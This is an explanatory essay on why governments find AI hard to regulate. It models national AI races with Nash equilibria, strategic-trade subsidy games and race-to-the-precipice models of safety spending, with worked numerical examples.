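# Nash equilibria in national AI races and why governments struggle to regulate AI

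## What a Nash equilibrium is, and how to describe an AI race as a game

In an AI race, countries compete to develop and use more capable artificial intelligence sooner than their rivals. Governments take part by supporting their own AI firms and deciding how strictly to regulate them. Many officials believe the competition leaves them little room to regulate, because they expect a country with strict rules to fall behind countries without them.

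American officials stated this view in 2026. In May President Trump postponed an executive order on AI because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", as PBS reported in *Trump explains why he postponed signing AI executive order*. In June David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", warned that overregulation could end the country's lead over China, which he put at six to nine months, according to Moriarty (2026), in *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. In September the head of the AI company Anthropic called for slower development, and a day later Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins". Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, also quoted the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, who wanted "some guardrails" but not if they sacrificed the American edge.

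Some analysts reject the game's premises. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, said in The Star's *Trump scraps signing AI executive order to keep 'lead' over China* (2026) that safety rules need not compromise innovation. The same article reported that China's cabinet was itself planning to accelerate comprehensive AI legislation.

The officials' claim combines a forecast of what other governments will do with a judgement about the best response. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, provides a way to examine each part separately. It also covers a case the officials rarely discuss, in which every government reasons as they do.

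### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

The definitions still in use come from John Nash's *Non-Cooperative Games* (1951). The players of a game are the parties that make decisions. A strategy is a course of action open to a player. In the simplest games it is a single move, and in longer games it is a full plan for responding to whatever the others might do. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player, by that player's own standards, and it depends on every player's strategy.

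A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Everyone in it is playing a best response to everyone else. Write s for the whole set of choices, pᵢ for the payoff of player i, and (s; rᵢ) for the same set after player i alone switches to rᵢ. Then s is an equilibrium if

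pᵢ(s) ≥ pᵢ(s; rᵢ) for every player i and every alternative rᵢ.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by switching alone, but two players may still both do better by switching together. An equilibrium is sub-optimal if all the players would prefer another outcome they could reach together. This standard uses only the players' own payoffs, so harm to people outside the game, such as the citizens of third countries, counts only as far as some player cares about it.

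Nash assumed that the players do not communicate or collaborate. A treaty with real penalties would change the payoffs, so an analyst would have to work out the equilibria again.

### Three games with the same two moves

Suppose that countries A and B each choose either to restrain (spend modestly and regulate firmly) or to race (subsidise and deregulate). The illustrative numbers in the tables below rank the outcomes for each country from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number first. To find the equilibria, we identify A's best response to each of B's moves, then B's best response to each of A's. Any cell where both countries are playing best responses is an equilibrium.

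| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. This is sub-optimal because each country gets 2, while joint restraint would give each 3. The game is called the prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners whom a prosecutor questions separately. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint silence to joint confession.

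The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that this argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. Neither has to guess what the other will do. A government with these payoffs would therefore race even if it knew its rival was holding back, so if it cites the rival's conduct to explain why it is racing, it gives only part of its reason.

| Stag hunt | B restrains | B races |
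|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In a stag hunt, the hunters catch a stag only if all of them keep their posts, but any one of them can leave to chase a rabbit. Applied to an AI race, this means country A prefers restraint if country B restrains (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and racing if B races (2 rather than 1). The same is true for B, so joint restraint and joint racing are both equilibria, though both countries do worse when they race. An official who says "we would regulate if they did" is describing these payoffs rather than those of the prisoner's dilemma.

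If the numbers measure how much the outcomes matter, and not just their order, we can also work out how much A must trust B for restraint to be the better choice. Let q be A's estimate of the chance that B restrains. A's average payoff is 4q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 3q if it restrains and 3q + 2(1 − q) = 2 + q if it races, so restraint is better when q is more than one half. When q is exactly one half, A is indifferent, and this gives the game another equilibrium, in which each country chooses its move at random with equal odds. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed.

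| Chicken | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* notes that the order of preferences is the same as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that the last two outcomes are swapped, so a collision is now worse than humiliation. If country B holds back, A does best to race (4 against 3). If B races, A does best to hold back (2 against 1). The equilibria in pure strategies are therefore the two outcomes in which one country races and the other holds back. Neither is sub-optimal in the sense above, since the country that races would be worse off in any other outcome. With these payoffs, a rival's racing is a reason to hold back, which is the opposite of what the officials argued.

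The political scientist Kenneth Oye describes two other patterns, Harmony and Deadlock, in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985). In Harmony, a player prefers to cooperate whatever the others do, while in Deadlock at least one player prefers joint conflict to joint cooperation. A government that thinks the dangers of AI are slight and its rewards immense may be in Deadlock. It would then race without regret and gain nothing from an agreement. Oye passes on a colleague's advice that someone who sees conflict should first suspect Deadlock, before asking why the players failed to act on a common interest.

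A verbal description rarely settles which game is being played. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, a set of test scenarios for language models, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) associate capability races with the prisoner's dilemma, brinkmanship with chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. But when they had a language model match 604 AI risks involving several parties to six standard games, each risk fitted three games on average. They asked for generous matching, which raised the figure, but the difficulty is real. Only the order of the payoffs determines which game it is, and that order depends on how an analyst sets up the game.

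### From AI policy to a game

Much of the literature models the race as a game between two players. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) justifies this on the grounds that computing power and talent are concentrated in very few countries. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), also models two countries and assumes that governments steer their firms. The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) instead make firms the players in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, though they think their results might carry over to the United States and China. The choice of players also matters in politics. When AI executives asked for regulation in September 2026, Sacks replied that they could slow down on their own, which treats firms as the players who matter, even though his warning about China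 gives that role to countries.

Adding countries to the game can make governments race when they would otherwise show restraint. Suppose that restraint lowers a government's own payoff by 1 but produces safety worth 3, which all governments share equally. With two governments, each gets back 1.5 from its own restraint, more than the 1 it gives up, so each will restrain itself without prompting. With four, each gets back only 0.75, so racing is better whatever the others do, even though each would be 2 better off if all four restrained themselves than if all four raced. Oye also expects cooperation to become harder as the number of states grows.

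A game can offer players a few broad moves or many finer ones. Roussel and colleagues let a state only race or pause, because they say governments actually decide this way, and they assign racing a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can choose any speed from a standstill to the maximum and change it at any moment. Combining subsidies and lax rules into a single "race" move keeps the tables small, but it leaves out a government that subsidises heavily and regulates strictly. If two governments each choose separately whether to subsidise heavily and whether to regulate strictly, each has four moves and the table has sixteen cells.

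Timing matters as much. In Abraham and colleagues' model, each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. If a game is repeated, each player can reward or punish the other's earlier choices. Nash observed in the early 1950s that a prisoner's dilemma with no fixed last round has an equilibrium in which each side cooperates until the other defects, then defects in every later round.

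Repeating a game can also create a dilemma that a single round lacks. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players earn 2 each per round if both develop AI unsafely and 1 each if both are safe, so a single round is a Deadlock. Over a whole race, however, unsafe players build up a risk of losing everything. Two safe players can expect 59 each, while two unsafe players can expect 68 each multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster. Once the risk of disaster passes 9/68, or about 13 per cent, both players would do better if both were safe, even though the unsafe move still earns more in every round.

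The hardest choice is what to assume governments want. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms want profit, which rises with their own capability and falls with their rival's. Roussel and colleagues list a state's main interests as survival, prosperity and position among other states. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent put position first when he said the "biggest risk" of the technology was China surpassing the United States, according to a page from the Office of Senator Banks (2026). An analyst has to weight growth, military position and safety and combine them into a single number, and the choice of weights can determine the result before the game is analyzed.

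*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives country i the payoff mᵢ − ψmⱼ, where mᵢ is its own AI capability, mⱼ is its rival's, and ψ measures the rivalry between them. If safety work slows capability, each country does best to cut that work to the minimum, whatever the rival does. Whether this leaves both worse off than joint restraint depends on ψ. Suppose each country reaches a capability of 10 if both race and 6 if both restrain. With ψ at 2, joint racing gives each −10 and joint restraint gives −6, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With ψ at 1, both outcomes give 0. With ψ at one half, racing gives 5 and restraint gives 3, so both countries prefer racing and the game is Deadlock. When rivalry is moderate, with ψ at 1 or below, the dilemma appears only if governments also count the danger of the technology as a harm to themselves.

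### Subsidies and regulation

A subsidy here means any public support that lowers a domestic AI firm's costs, such as a grant, a tax credit, a cheap loan, or computing power, land or energy below the market price. It also includes other help in kind. In the American Presidency Project's *Remarks Prior to a Dinner for Technology Business Leaders* (2025), Trump tells his guests that the government is "making it very easy for you in terms of electric capacity".

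Regulation means binding rules on how firms build, test, release or use AI systems. A government may require a licence before training or release, demand safety tests, make firms report accidents or publish information, cap the computing power used to build a system, restrict the data firms may use, ban particular uses, or make developers liable for harm. Export controls and investment restrictions, which Abraham and colleagues mention among the tools of recent American administrations, can also hold back a rival, so they need a separate move in the model.

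Tests and approvals take a firm time and money, so safety acts as what Roussel and colleagues call "a tax on capability". A government that lifts these requirements lowers the firm's costs much as a grant would, but the public takes on more risk instead of providing the money.

### Reading an equilibrium

Joint racing can be an equilibrium without being inevitable. Roussel and colleagues stress that the method identifies stable outcomes and does not predict what the other player will do. In 1950 Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, had a pair of colleagues play a prisoner's dilemma a hundred times, and the two did not settle into constant defection, the equilibrium strategy. Nash replied that a long series is a different game from a single round, and that people cannot be expected to reason backwards through a hundred moves. His reply is fair, but it also implies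 that real players may not reach an equilibrium that exists in theory.

A Nash equilibrium is not necessarily a good outcome, only one where no player gains by changing strategy alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that Flood and Dresher were interested in their game, the prisoner's dilemma, because they saw it as a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games. Even if an official shows that a country would lose by regulating while its rivals race, all of the countries might still be better off regulating together.

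A game can have several equilibria, and one of Nash's own two-person examples has three. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, racing and a cautious pace are both equilibria when the risk of disaster is intermediate. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the contest over superintelligence is a problem of trust, like the stag hunt, rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In such games, each government's best policy depends on what it expects the others to do, so a government that declares regulation impossible gives its rivals a reason to race.

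## How to work out when two governments will both subsidise and both lose

An analyst can work out which game two governments are playing when they subsidise their firms by deriving the governments' payoffs from the market in which the firms compete. Economists have done this since the early 1980s in their work on strategic trade policy, which is government support intended to shift profits from foreign firms to domestic ones in a market with few sellers. The number of sellers must be small because competition among many keeps long-run profits close to zero. A government then has almost no profit to capture, and an export subsidy only makes the product cheaper for foreigners.

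### Why a subsidy makes a rival retreat

*International R&D Rivalry and Industrial Strategy* (Spencer and Brander, 1983) models two firms in different countries that sell everything they make to buyers in a third country. Each firm would earn more if it could convince its rival that it was about to expand, because the rival would then cut back. An announcement alone will not convince the rival, because both firms know that expanding loses money unless the other cuts back.

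A subsidy solves this problem by lowering the firm's costs, so the larger output becomes the one the firm would choose anyway, and the rival produces less. The payment itself only moves money from taxpayers to shareholders. The country gains because the foreign firm gives up sales, which raises the home firm's profit by more than the subsidy.

The government has to move first and be unable to change its mind. Brander (1995) points out in *Strategic Trade Policy* that once the rival has retreated, the government would like to cancel the subsidy and keep the gain. If the firms expect that, the policy fails. Spencer and Brander suggested that governments can commit because they change tax and subsidy rates slowly and have a reputation to protect across many other policies. Their model excludes a state that takes its directions from a corporation, so it would not cover an AI company with enough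 influence to set its own subsidy.

In the 1983 model, the government subsidises research and development (R&D), which later lowers production costs. In 1985 the same economists published a simpler version in which the government subsidises each unit exported, and school algebra is enough to find its equilibrium.

### The game in numbers

In this hypothetical example, one firm in country 1 and one in country 2 sell the same product to buyers in a third country. If they sell q₁ and q₂ units, the price is a − q₁ − q₂. Each unit costs c to produce, and a − c = 12. Government i pays its firm sᵢ per unit, perhaps as a discount on electricity.

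Firm 1's profit is (12 − q₁ − q₂ + s₁)q₁. For a given q₂, profit is highest at q₁ = (12 + s₁ − q₂)/2, so each extra unit from firm 2 lowers firm 1's best output by half a unit. Firm 2 has the matching equation, and solving the two together gives

qᵢ = (12 + 2sᵢ − sⱼ)/3.

Raising a subsidy by 1 therefore adds two-thirds of a unit to the home firm's output and takes one-third from the foreign firm's. At these outputs each firm's margin, including the subsidy, equals its output, so its profit is qᵢ². Subtracting the cost of the subsidy gives national welfare:

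Wᵢ = qᵢ² − sᵢqᵢ.

Without subsidies, each firm sells 4 units and each country gets 16. If only government 1 subsidises, its welfare is (12 + 2s₁)(12 − s₁)/9, which is highest at a subsidy of 3. Firm 1 then sells 6 units and firm 2 sells 3, so country 1 gets 18 and country 2 gets 9. The outcome would be the same if firm 1 were a Stackelberg leader, meaning a firm that fixes its output first and leaves its rival to adapt.

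Government 2 can reason the same way. Each government's best response is

sᵢ = (12 − sⱼ)/4,

and the two best responses meet where both pay 2.4. Each firm then sells 4.8 units, and each country gets 4.8² − 2.4 × 4.8 = 11.52. If only one government pays 2.4, its country gets 17.92 and the other gets 10.24.

| National welfare (country 1, country 2) | Country 2 pays nothing | Country 2 pays 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
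| **Country 1 pays nothing** | 16, 16 | 10.24, 17.92 |
| **Country 1 pays 2.4** | 17.92, 10.24 | 11.52, 11.52 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by subsidising, whether the other doesn't (17.92 against 16) or does (11.52 against 10.24), but both would be better off if neither did (16 each). Spencer and Brander's (2008) *Strategic trade policy*, an entry in the New Palgrave economics dictionary, shows the same pattern with made-up figures for Airbus and Boeing. Europe and the United States each get 25 if neither subsidises and 10 if both do. If only one subsidises, it gets 35 and the other gets 5.

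When both governments subsidise, the firms gain but their countries lose. Each firm's profit rises from 16 to 23.04, but its taxpayers pay 11.52, which is more than the 7.04 increase in profit. So when a firm urges its government to match foreign subsidies, the policy may serve the firm's interest but not the country's.

Here, a government's best response is to subsidise less when its rival subsidises more. It should pay 3 if its rival pays nothing but only 2.4 if its rival pays 2.4, because the rival's subsidy has already taken some of the available profit. This makes the two governments' policies strategic substitutes. They would be strategic complements if more of one raised the other's best response. The government should still subsidise in both cases, but the common political argument that it must subsidise more because its rival does is wrong in this case.

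### What the buyers gain

The buyers in the third country benefit from the subsidy war. Economists measure buyers' gain from their purchases as the most they would have paid minus what they do pay, which here equals half the square of total output.

| Policy | Country 1 | Country 2 | Buyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither subsidises | 16 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Only country 1 pays 2.4 | 17.92 | 10.24 | 38.72 | 66.88 |
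| Both pay 2.4 | 11.52 | 11.52 | 46.08 | 69.12 |
| Both tax exports at 3 | 18 | 18 | 18 | 54 |

In equilibrium, the two governments lose 8.96 between them and the buyers gain 14.08, so the three countries' total rises from 64 to 69.12. The total rises because two firms with market power sell too little, and the subsidies push their output closer to the level at which price equals cost. The total leaves out any harm from the additional AI, which could turn the gain into a loss.

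The last row of the table shows what the two governments would choose together if they cared only about themselves. They would tax exports and share a monopoly profit, not just stop their subsidies. Spencer and Brander (1983) showed that the equivalent holds for research, where the jointly best policy for the producing countries is a tax on R&D. Stegemann writes in *Policy rivalry among industrial states* (1989) that models of this kind disturbed economists because they contradicted the classical view that a country's interest is in harmony with the world's.

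Whether both governments lose also depends on where the buyers are. Suppose the two producing countries each have half of all the buyers, and their governments count the buyers' gains. Each government then pays a subsidy of 6 per unit, the price falls to cost, and each country gets 36, compared with 32 without subsidies. With these figures, both lose only if third countries make up more than about 24 per cent of the market, or if the governments ignore their own buyers' gains.

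### When a government should not subsidise

So far the firms have chosen quantities, and the price has adjusted. Eaton and Grossman (1986), in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly*, found that if firms choose prices instead and all output goes abroad, the best policy is generally a tax rather than a subsidy. A subsidy would lead the home firm to cut its price, the foreign firm would follow, and both would earn less. A tax commits the home firm to a higher price, and the foreign firm can then raise its own.

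In a separate example, each firm sells 12 − 2p + r units when it charges p and its rival charges r, and there are no production costs. Without any policy, both firms charge 4 and each country gets 32. If each government sets the tax that suits it best, about 0.55 per unit, the price rises to about 4.36 and each country gets about 33.3. The rivalry between the governments benefits both of them, while buyers pay higher prices.

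Even with quantity competition, the case for a subsidy weakens once the cost of raising public money is counted. Taxes discourage work and investment, and Brander mentions estimates that raising one dollar costs the economy between $1.17 and $1.56. In the main illustration, a government should pay no subsidy if that cost is above $1.33, whatever its rival does. At $1.17, the best subsidy against an unsubsidised rival falls from 3 to about 1. Foreign ownership also weakens the case, because profits paid to foreign shareholders do not benefit the country. If foreigners own more than a quarter of the firm, the incentive to subsidise disappears.

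The best policy also depends on the number of firms. A subsidy to several domestic firms makes them compete harder with one another, and Brander notes that a country with many firms and few foreign rivals would do better to tax them. In the illustration, with one foreign firm, the best subsidy is zero if there are two home firms, and the best policy is a tax if there are three.

Inputs can also be too scarce for subsidies to work. Grossman and Dixit (1986), in *Targeted Export Promotion with Several Oligopolistic Industries*, considered several export industries that all need the same scarce resource, such as scientists. If the industries are alike and each needs a fixed amount of the resource per unit of output, the best policy is no subsidy, because one industry can expand only if another contracts. But Brander notes, drawing on later work by Ulph and Winters, that if scientists can move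 between countries, an R&D subsidy may be worthwhile because it draws them in from abroad.

Each of these points makes a subsidy less attractive to a government acting alone, but a large lead can make one country prefer the subsidy war. Spencer and Brander allowed for this in 1983. If firm 1's costs in the illustration fall by 4, a − c is 16 for firm 1 and still 12 for firm 2. In equilibrium, government 1 pays 4.8 per unit and government 2 pays 0.8. Country 1 gets 46.08, up from 44.44 without subsidies, while country 2 drops from 7.11 to 1.28. Country 1 would refuse an agreement to stop unless it got something else in return, so the game is now Deadlock. This happens when, without subsidies, the leading firm would sell more than about 2.15 times as much as its rival. The result also means that the strongest firms are the best candidates for support, although politicians hear more often from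 the weak ones.

The game changes again when the market has room for only one producer. In the first of Spencer and Brander's aircraft examples from 2008, a firm earns 50 if it enters alone, but both firms lose 5 if both enter. A European subsidy of 6 guarantees that Airbus enters, so Boeing stays out, and Europe gains up to 50 for a payment of 6. If both governments subsidise, both firms enter and each country loses 5. If neither subsidises and each firm is equally likely to get the market, each country has an expected gain of 25. These payoffs are ranked as in the game of chicken, so a government that believes "whoever wins AI wins" should stay out once its rival has credibly committed. For the game to be a prisoner's dilemma, the runner-up must still earn something worth defending.

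### Subsidies for research and investment

Most government support for AI firms helps them build or invent things. Few governments pay them per unit exported, partly because World Trade Organization rules ban direct export subsidies but contain no similar ban on investment subsidies. Spencer and Brander showed in 1983 that governments free to use both tools would subsidise exports and tax R&D, because rival firms already spend more on R&D than they need to produce their output at the lowest cost.

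The incentive to subsidise investment also depends less on how firms compete than the incentive to subsidise exports does. *Multilateral Subsidy Games* (Leahy and Neary, 2009) models any number of countries with one firm each. Governments set subsidies, firms invest, and then the firms compete on either quantity or price. With linear demand, every government subsidises investment in both cases. A subsidised firm invests more and takes sales from its foreign rivals. Because those rivals expect fewer sales, they gain less from cutting their own costs and so invest less, even if the firms later compete on price.

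Whether the governments then lose depends on how much of a firm's research its rivals can use. Let β be the fraction of a firm's cost saving that spills over to each rival, and let e measure how similar their products are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Leahy and Neary found that when firms compete on quantity and sell everything abroad, governments subsidise too much if β is below e/2, and a ban on subsidies would make them all better off. If β is above e/2, one firm's research raises its rivals' profits, so governments acting separately subsidise too little and a ban would make them worse off. When e is 0.8, the threshold is a spillover of 40 per cent. If two firms compete on price instead, the threshold rises to about 59 per cent, so a harmful subsidy war can occur over a wider range of spillovers.

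In AI, spillovers occur through diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to followers through publication, copying, staff moves or model outputs. Strong diffusion would make a subsidy contest commercially productive, because each government would be paying for research that the others also use, though officials often treat diffusion to a foreign rival as a loss. When governments also count the benefits to their own consumers, a ban on subsidies is certain to help only if products are nearly identical and there are almost no spillovers.

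Trade retaliation may not remove the incentive to subsidise either. Importing countries can charge a countervailing duty, a tariff that offsets a foreign subsidy. *Capital subsidies countervailing duties* (1988) shows that a country still gains from a small enough subsidy for additional capital, even after paying the largest duty that trade rules then allowed. Data centres and chip plants are capital of this kind.

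### Products that gain value from their users

In *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets*, Hashimzade and Sun (2026) question the result that both countries lose. They study products with network effects, which become more useful as more people adopt them, for example because more compatible services appear. Each buyer ignores the value her purchase adds for others, so the market sells too little. A subsidy can correct this shortfall as well as capture profit.

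The model has one firm in each of two countries, but all the buyers live in the home country. Both governments announce their policies, and then the firms choose their output and R&D. Each government pays a share of its own firm's R&D costs. The home government can also tax the foreign firm's sales or, with a negative tax, subsidise them. The strength of the network effect is b, between 0 and 1. The similarity of the products is m, which is 1 for identical products, 0 for unrelated ones and negative for complements, where sales of one help the other.

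In this model the subsidies are strategic complements, the opposite of the export illustration. For R&D that lowers costs, the foreign government's best response can be rearranged as

s₁ = m² / (2(1 − b₁)Γ₂), where Γ₂ = 2(1 − b₂) − 1/((1 − s₂)φ₂).

Country 1 is the foreign country, country 2 is the home country, and φ₂ measures how expensive R&D is for the home firm. The home firm cuts its output when the foreign firm expands, and the larger Γ₂ is, the smaller the cut. A higher home subsidy s₂ makes Γ₂ smaller. The home firm then adjusts its R&D more strongly to its sales, so it cuts its output more when it loses sales, and the foreign government gains more by getting its own firm to expand. An export subsidy has no such effect, because a firm cuts its output by half a unit for each unit its rival adds, whatever the subsidy.

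The response is modest with figures like theirs. If m is 0.25, b is 0.3 for both products and φ₂ is 2.5, raising the home subsidy from zero to 40 per cent of R&D costs raises the foreign government's best subsidy from about 4.5 to 6.1 per cent. The subsidies remain complements when b is zero, so the pattern comes from sharing R&D costs and does not depend on network effects. Hashimzade and Sun consider this pattern consistent with the sequence of subsidies for semiconductors and electric vehicles in the United States, the European Union and China. It is, but governments reacting to the same shortage or fashion could produce a similar sequence.

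Hashimzade and Sun compared welfare numerically because the full model has no neat solution. They focused on two degrees of similarity, m = 0.25 and m = 0.01. When m is 0.25, the home country gains from the policy contest and the foreign country loses at every workable strength of the network effect. Together, the two countries lose when the effect is weak and gain when it is strong. When m is 0.01, the foreign country's loss is small and shrinks as the network effect grows. It eventually becomes a gain, at which point both countries are better off than with no policy. Both also gain when the products are complementary and the network effect is strong enough. Both gain under a wider range of conditions when R&D improves the product than when it cuts the product's cost, because a better product attracts users directly.

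This is an exception to the prisoner's dilemma, but a narrow one for rivals. Two products with m at 0.01 barely compete. If the products are substitutes at all, both countries gain only when the home government subsidises imports, which in AI would mean paying its own citizens to use the rival's systems. A government that fears being overtaken is unlikely to do that. The exception is more useful to countries whose products complement each other, such as one that makes chips and another that makes the equipment or software for them.

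### Models, chips and cloud computing

The chip market is close to the one in the original theory. A few firms dominate the advanced end, new plants take years to build, and a firm can sell roughly what its plants can make, so quantity competition is a fair description. Chips also have network effects, because programmers write software for the ones already in wide use. But Hashimzade and Sun class improvements in manufacturing yield as cost-cutting R&D, for which mutual gains are harder to reach. And where export controls keep a firm out of a market, it has no sales there for a subsidised foreign rival to take.

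AI developers compete partly on price, but their computing power limits how many users they can serve. They publish prices that customers can compare, and one more user needs no new research. If capacity were unlimited, Eaton and Grossman's argument would apply, and subsidising the use of a model abroad would mostly start a price war at the taxpayer's expense. But a developer without spare capacity cannot take its rival's customers by cutting prices. Leahy and Neary describe a model by Maggi in which firms build capacity and then compete on price. The result can resemble price or quantity competition, depending on how costly it is to produce beyond capacity, but the best investment subsidy is positive in every case. Support for computing power or research can therefore benefit a government even where support for sales does not.

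Subsidies work in these models because the government can commit in advance and the firm cannot. Neary and Leahy (2000), in *Strategic Trade and Industrial Policy Towards Dynamic Oligopolies*, showed that if the firm can commit as well as its government, the best subsidy is zero. A cloud computing company, which rents out computing power, has made a commitment that rivals can see once it has sunk its own money into a large data centre. The same paper adds that if governments cannot commit years ahead, firms may overinvest now to qualify for more help later.

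Governments that care about relative position, as Bessent does, can face the dilemma even when commercial motives alone would not create it. If each government in the illustration counts half of the rival firm's profit as a loss to itself, the equilibrium subsidy rises from 2.4 to 6 per unit, the price falls to cost, and each country's net commercial gain drops from 11.52 to zero. Governments also have a reason to subsidise when public money is more expensive. Starting from no subsidies, a government now gains by introducing one as long as a dollar of revenue costs the economy less than $1.67, which is above the range Brander mentions.

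## How subsidies change the amount spent on safety

In the export illustration, the three countries' combined gain from the subsidy war would become a loss if each extra unit of AI caused more than 3.2 in harm. The harm per unit depends on how much care developers take, which a subsidy can also change.

Researchers study how subsidies affect safety spending using models in which competitors divide their effort between speed and safety, and a disaster hurts all of them, including the careful ones. The central assumption is a safety-performance trade-off, which means that making a system safer requires giving up some speed or capability. If there were no trade-off, a competitor could be as safe as it liked without falling behind.

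### A race that careful teams tend to lose

The simplest model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

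A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e enmity. It measures the winner's advantage, which is how much better off a team is coming first than second. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake, and that is then its chance of success. If the second team concedes, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. It concedes as long as this payoff is at least s − Δ, so the leader can choose a safety as high as Δ/e and still win. With enmity at 0.8 and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety of 0.5,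 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

Armstrong and colleagues do not discuss subsidies, but their formula can be applied to them. If a government raises its lagging team's capability by 0.2, the lead shrinks to 0.2, the leader cuts its safety to 0.25, and the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent. If the other government then gives its own team the same help, the lead and the danger return to their original levels, and both governments have spent money for nothing. Subsidising only the leader makes this race safer because it widens the lead.

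Teams choose differently when they know less about capabilities. A team that knows nobody's capability, including its own, weighs the slightly better chance of winning it gets by reducing safety against the extra danger in cases where it would have won anyway. With n teams, it chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), capped at 1, which is full safety. A team that knows only its own capability x chooses x/(en − e + 1), with the same cap, so the weakest teams take the greatest risks. These formulas give the following chances of disaster.

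| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1** | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| **2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger in every case. So does a higher μ, which means that skill matters more and corner-cutting less. The danger is lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. If teams do know their own capabilities, whether it is safer to keep them secret or reveal them depends on the other parameters.

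Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous, partly because the runner-up tends to be closer to the leader. A government that subsidises a new national champion therefore usually raises the risk by adding a competitor. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut corners on safety, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also found that each lab races harder when there are more labs, because each bears a smaller share of the danger it creates.

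### When cheaper computing power makes AI less safe

In Armstrong's model, teams cannot buy capability. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let them buy it in the form of computing power, which makes this the model closest to a real subsidy. Each competitor pays a price r per unit of computing power and uses an amount Xₚ to improve performance and Xₛ to improve safety. A subsidy lowers r. Performance p and safety s are

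p = B·Xₚᵝ and s = A·Xₛᵅ·p⁻ᶿ.

B and A measure how productive the two kinds of research are, while β and α measure how fast the results grow with computing power. If β or α is 0.5, quadrupling the computing power doubles the result. θ measures the trade-off between capability and safety. If it is above zero, a more capable system is harder to make safe. It could be below zero if only safe systems performed well in the market. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they were unsafe.

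A competitor's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance. Its chance of not causing a disaster is s/(1 + s), so s is the odds of safety. In the main version of the model, either competitor can cause a disaster, whoever wins. If σ is the chance that neither does, and d is what a disaster costs each of them, competitor i can expect

uᵢ = σqᵢ − (1 − σ)d − r(Xₛ + Xₚ).

Because algebra alone does not solve this game, Jensen and colleagues had a computer adjust each competitor's choice to the other's until the two reached a Nash equilibrium. They checked their claims over many sets of values, so the claims are observed patterns rather than theorems.

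The first claim is that when identical competitors all pay the same price for computing power, lowering that price makes a disaster more likely if θ is above α/β and less likely if it is below. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and each competitor uses four times as much computing power for both performance and safety research, performance doubles. The extra safety research alone would also double s, but the higher performance divides s by 2ᶿ. The two effects cancel out when θ is 1, and s falls by half when θ is 2.

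Competitors can also change how they split their computing power, which weakens the effect. In one example, a disaster costs each of two competitors half the value of the prize, and A is set so that each is at first 90 per cent likely to be safe. The initial chance of a disaster is therefore 19 per cent. Solving the model again with computing power at half the price gives these results.

| Trade-off | Chance of disaster at full price | At half price |
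|---|---|---|
| **θ = 0** | 19% | 15% |
| **θ = 1** | 19% | 19% |
| **θ = 2** | 19% | 20% |

When θ is 2, both competitors more than double the computing power they use for safety and increase what they use for performance by only about half. Their systems still become slightly less safe, because more capable systems are so much harder to secure. A government that judged safety by the resources going into it would conclude that its subsidy had worked. But the harm is small, since even a 90 per cent price cut raises the chance of disaster only to about 22 per cent.

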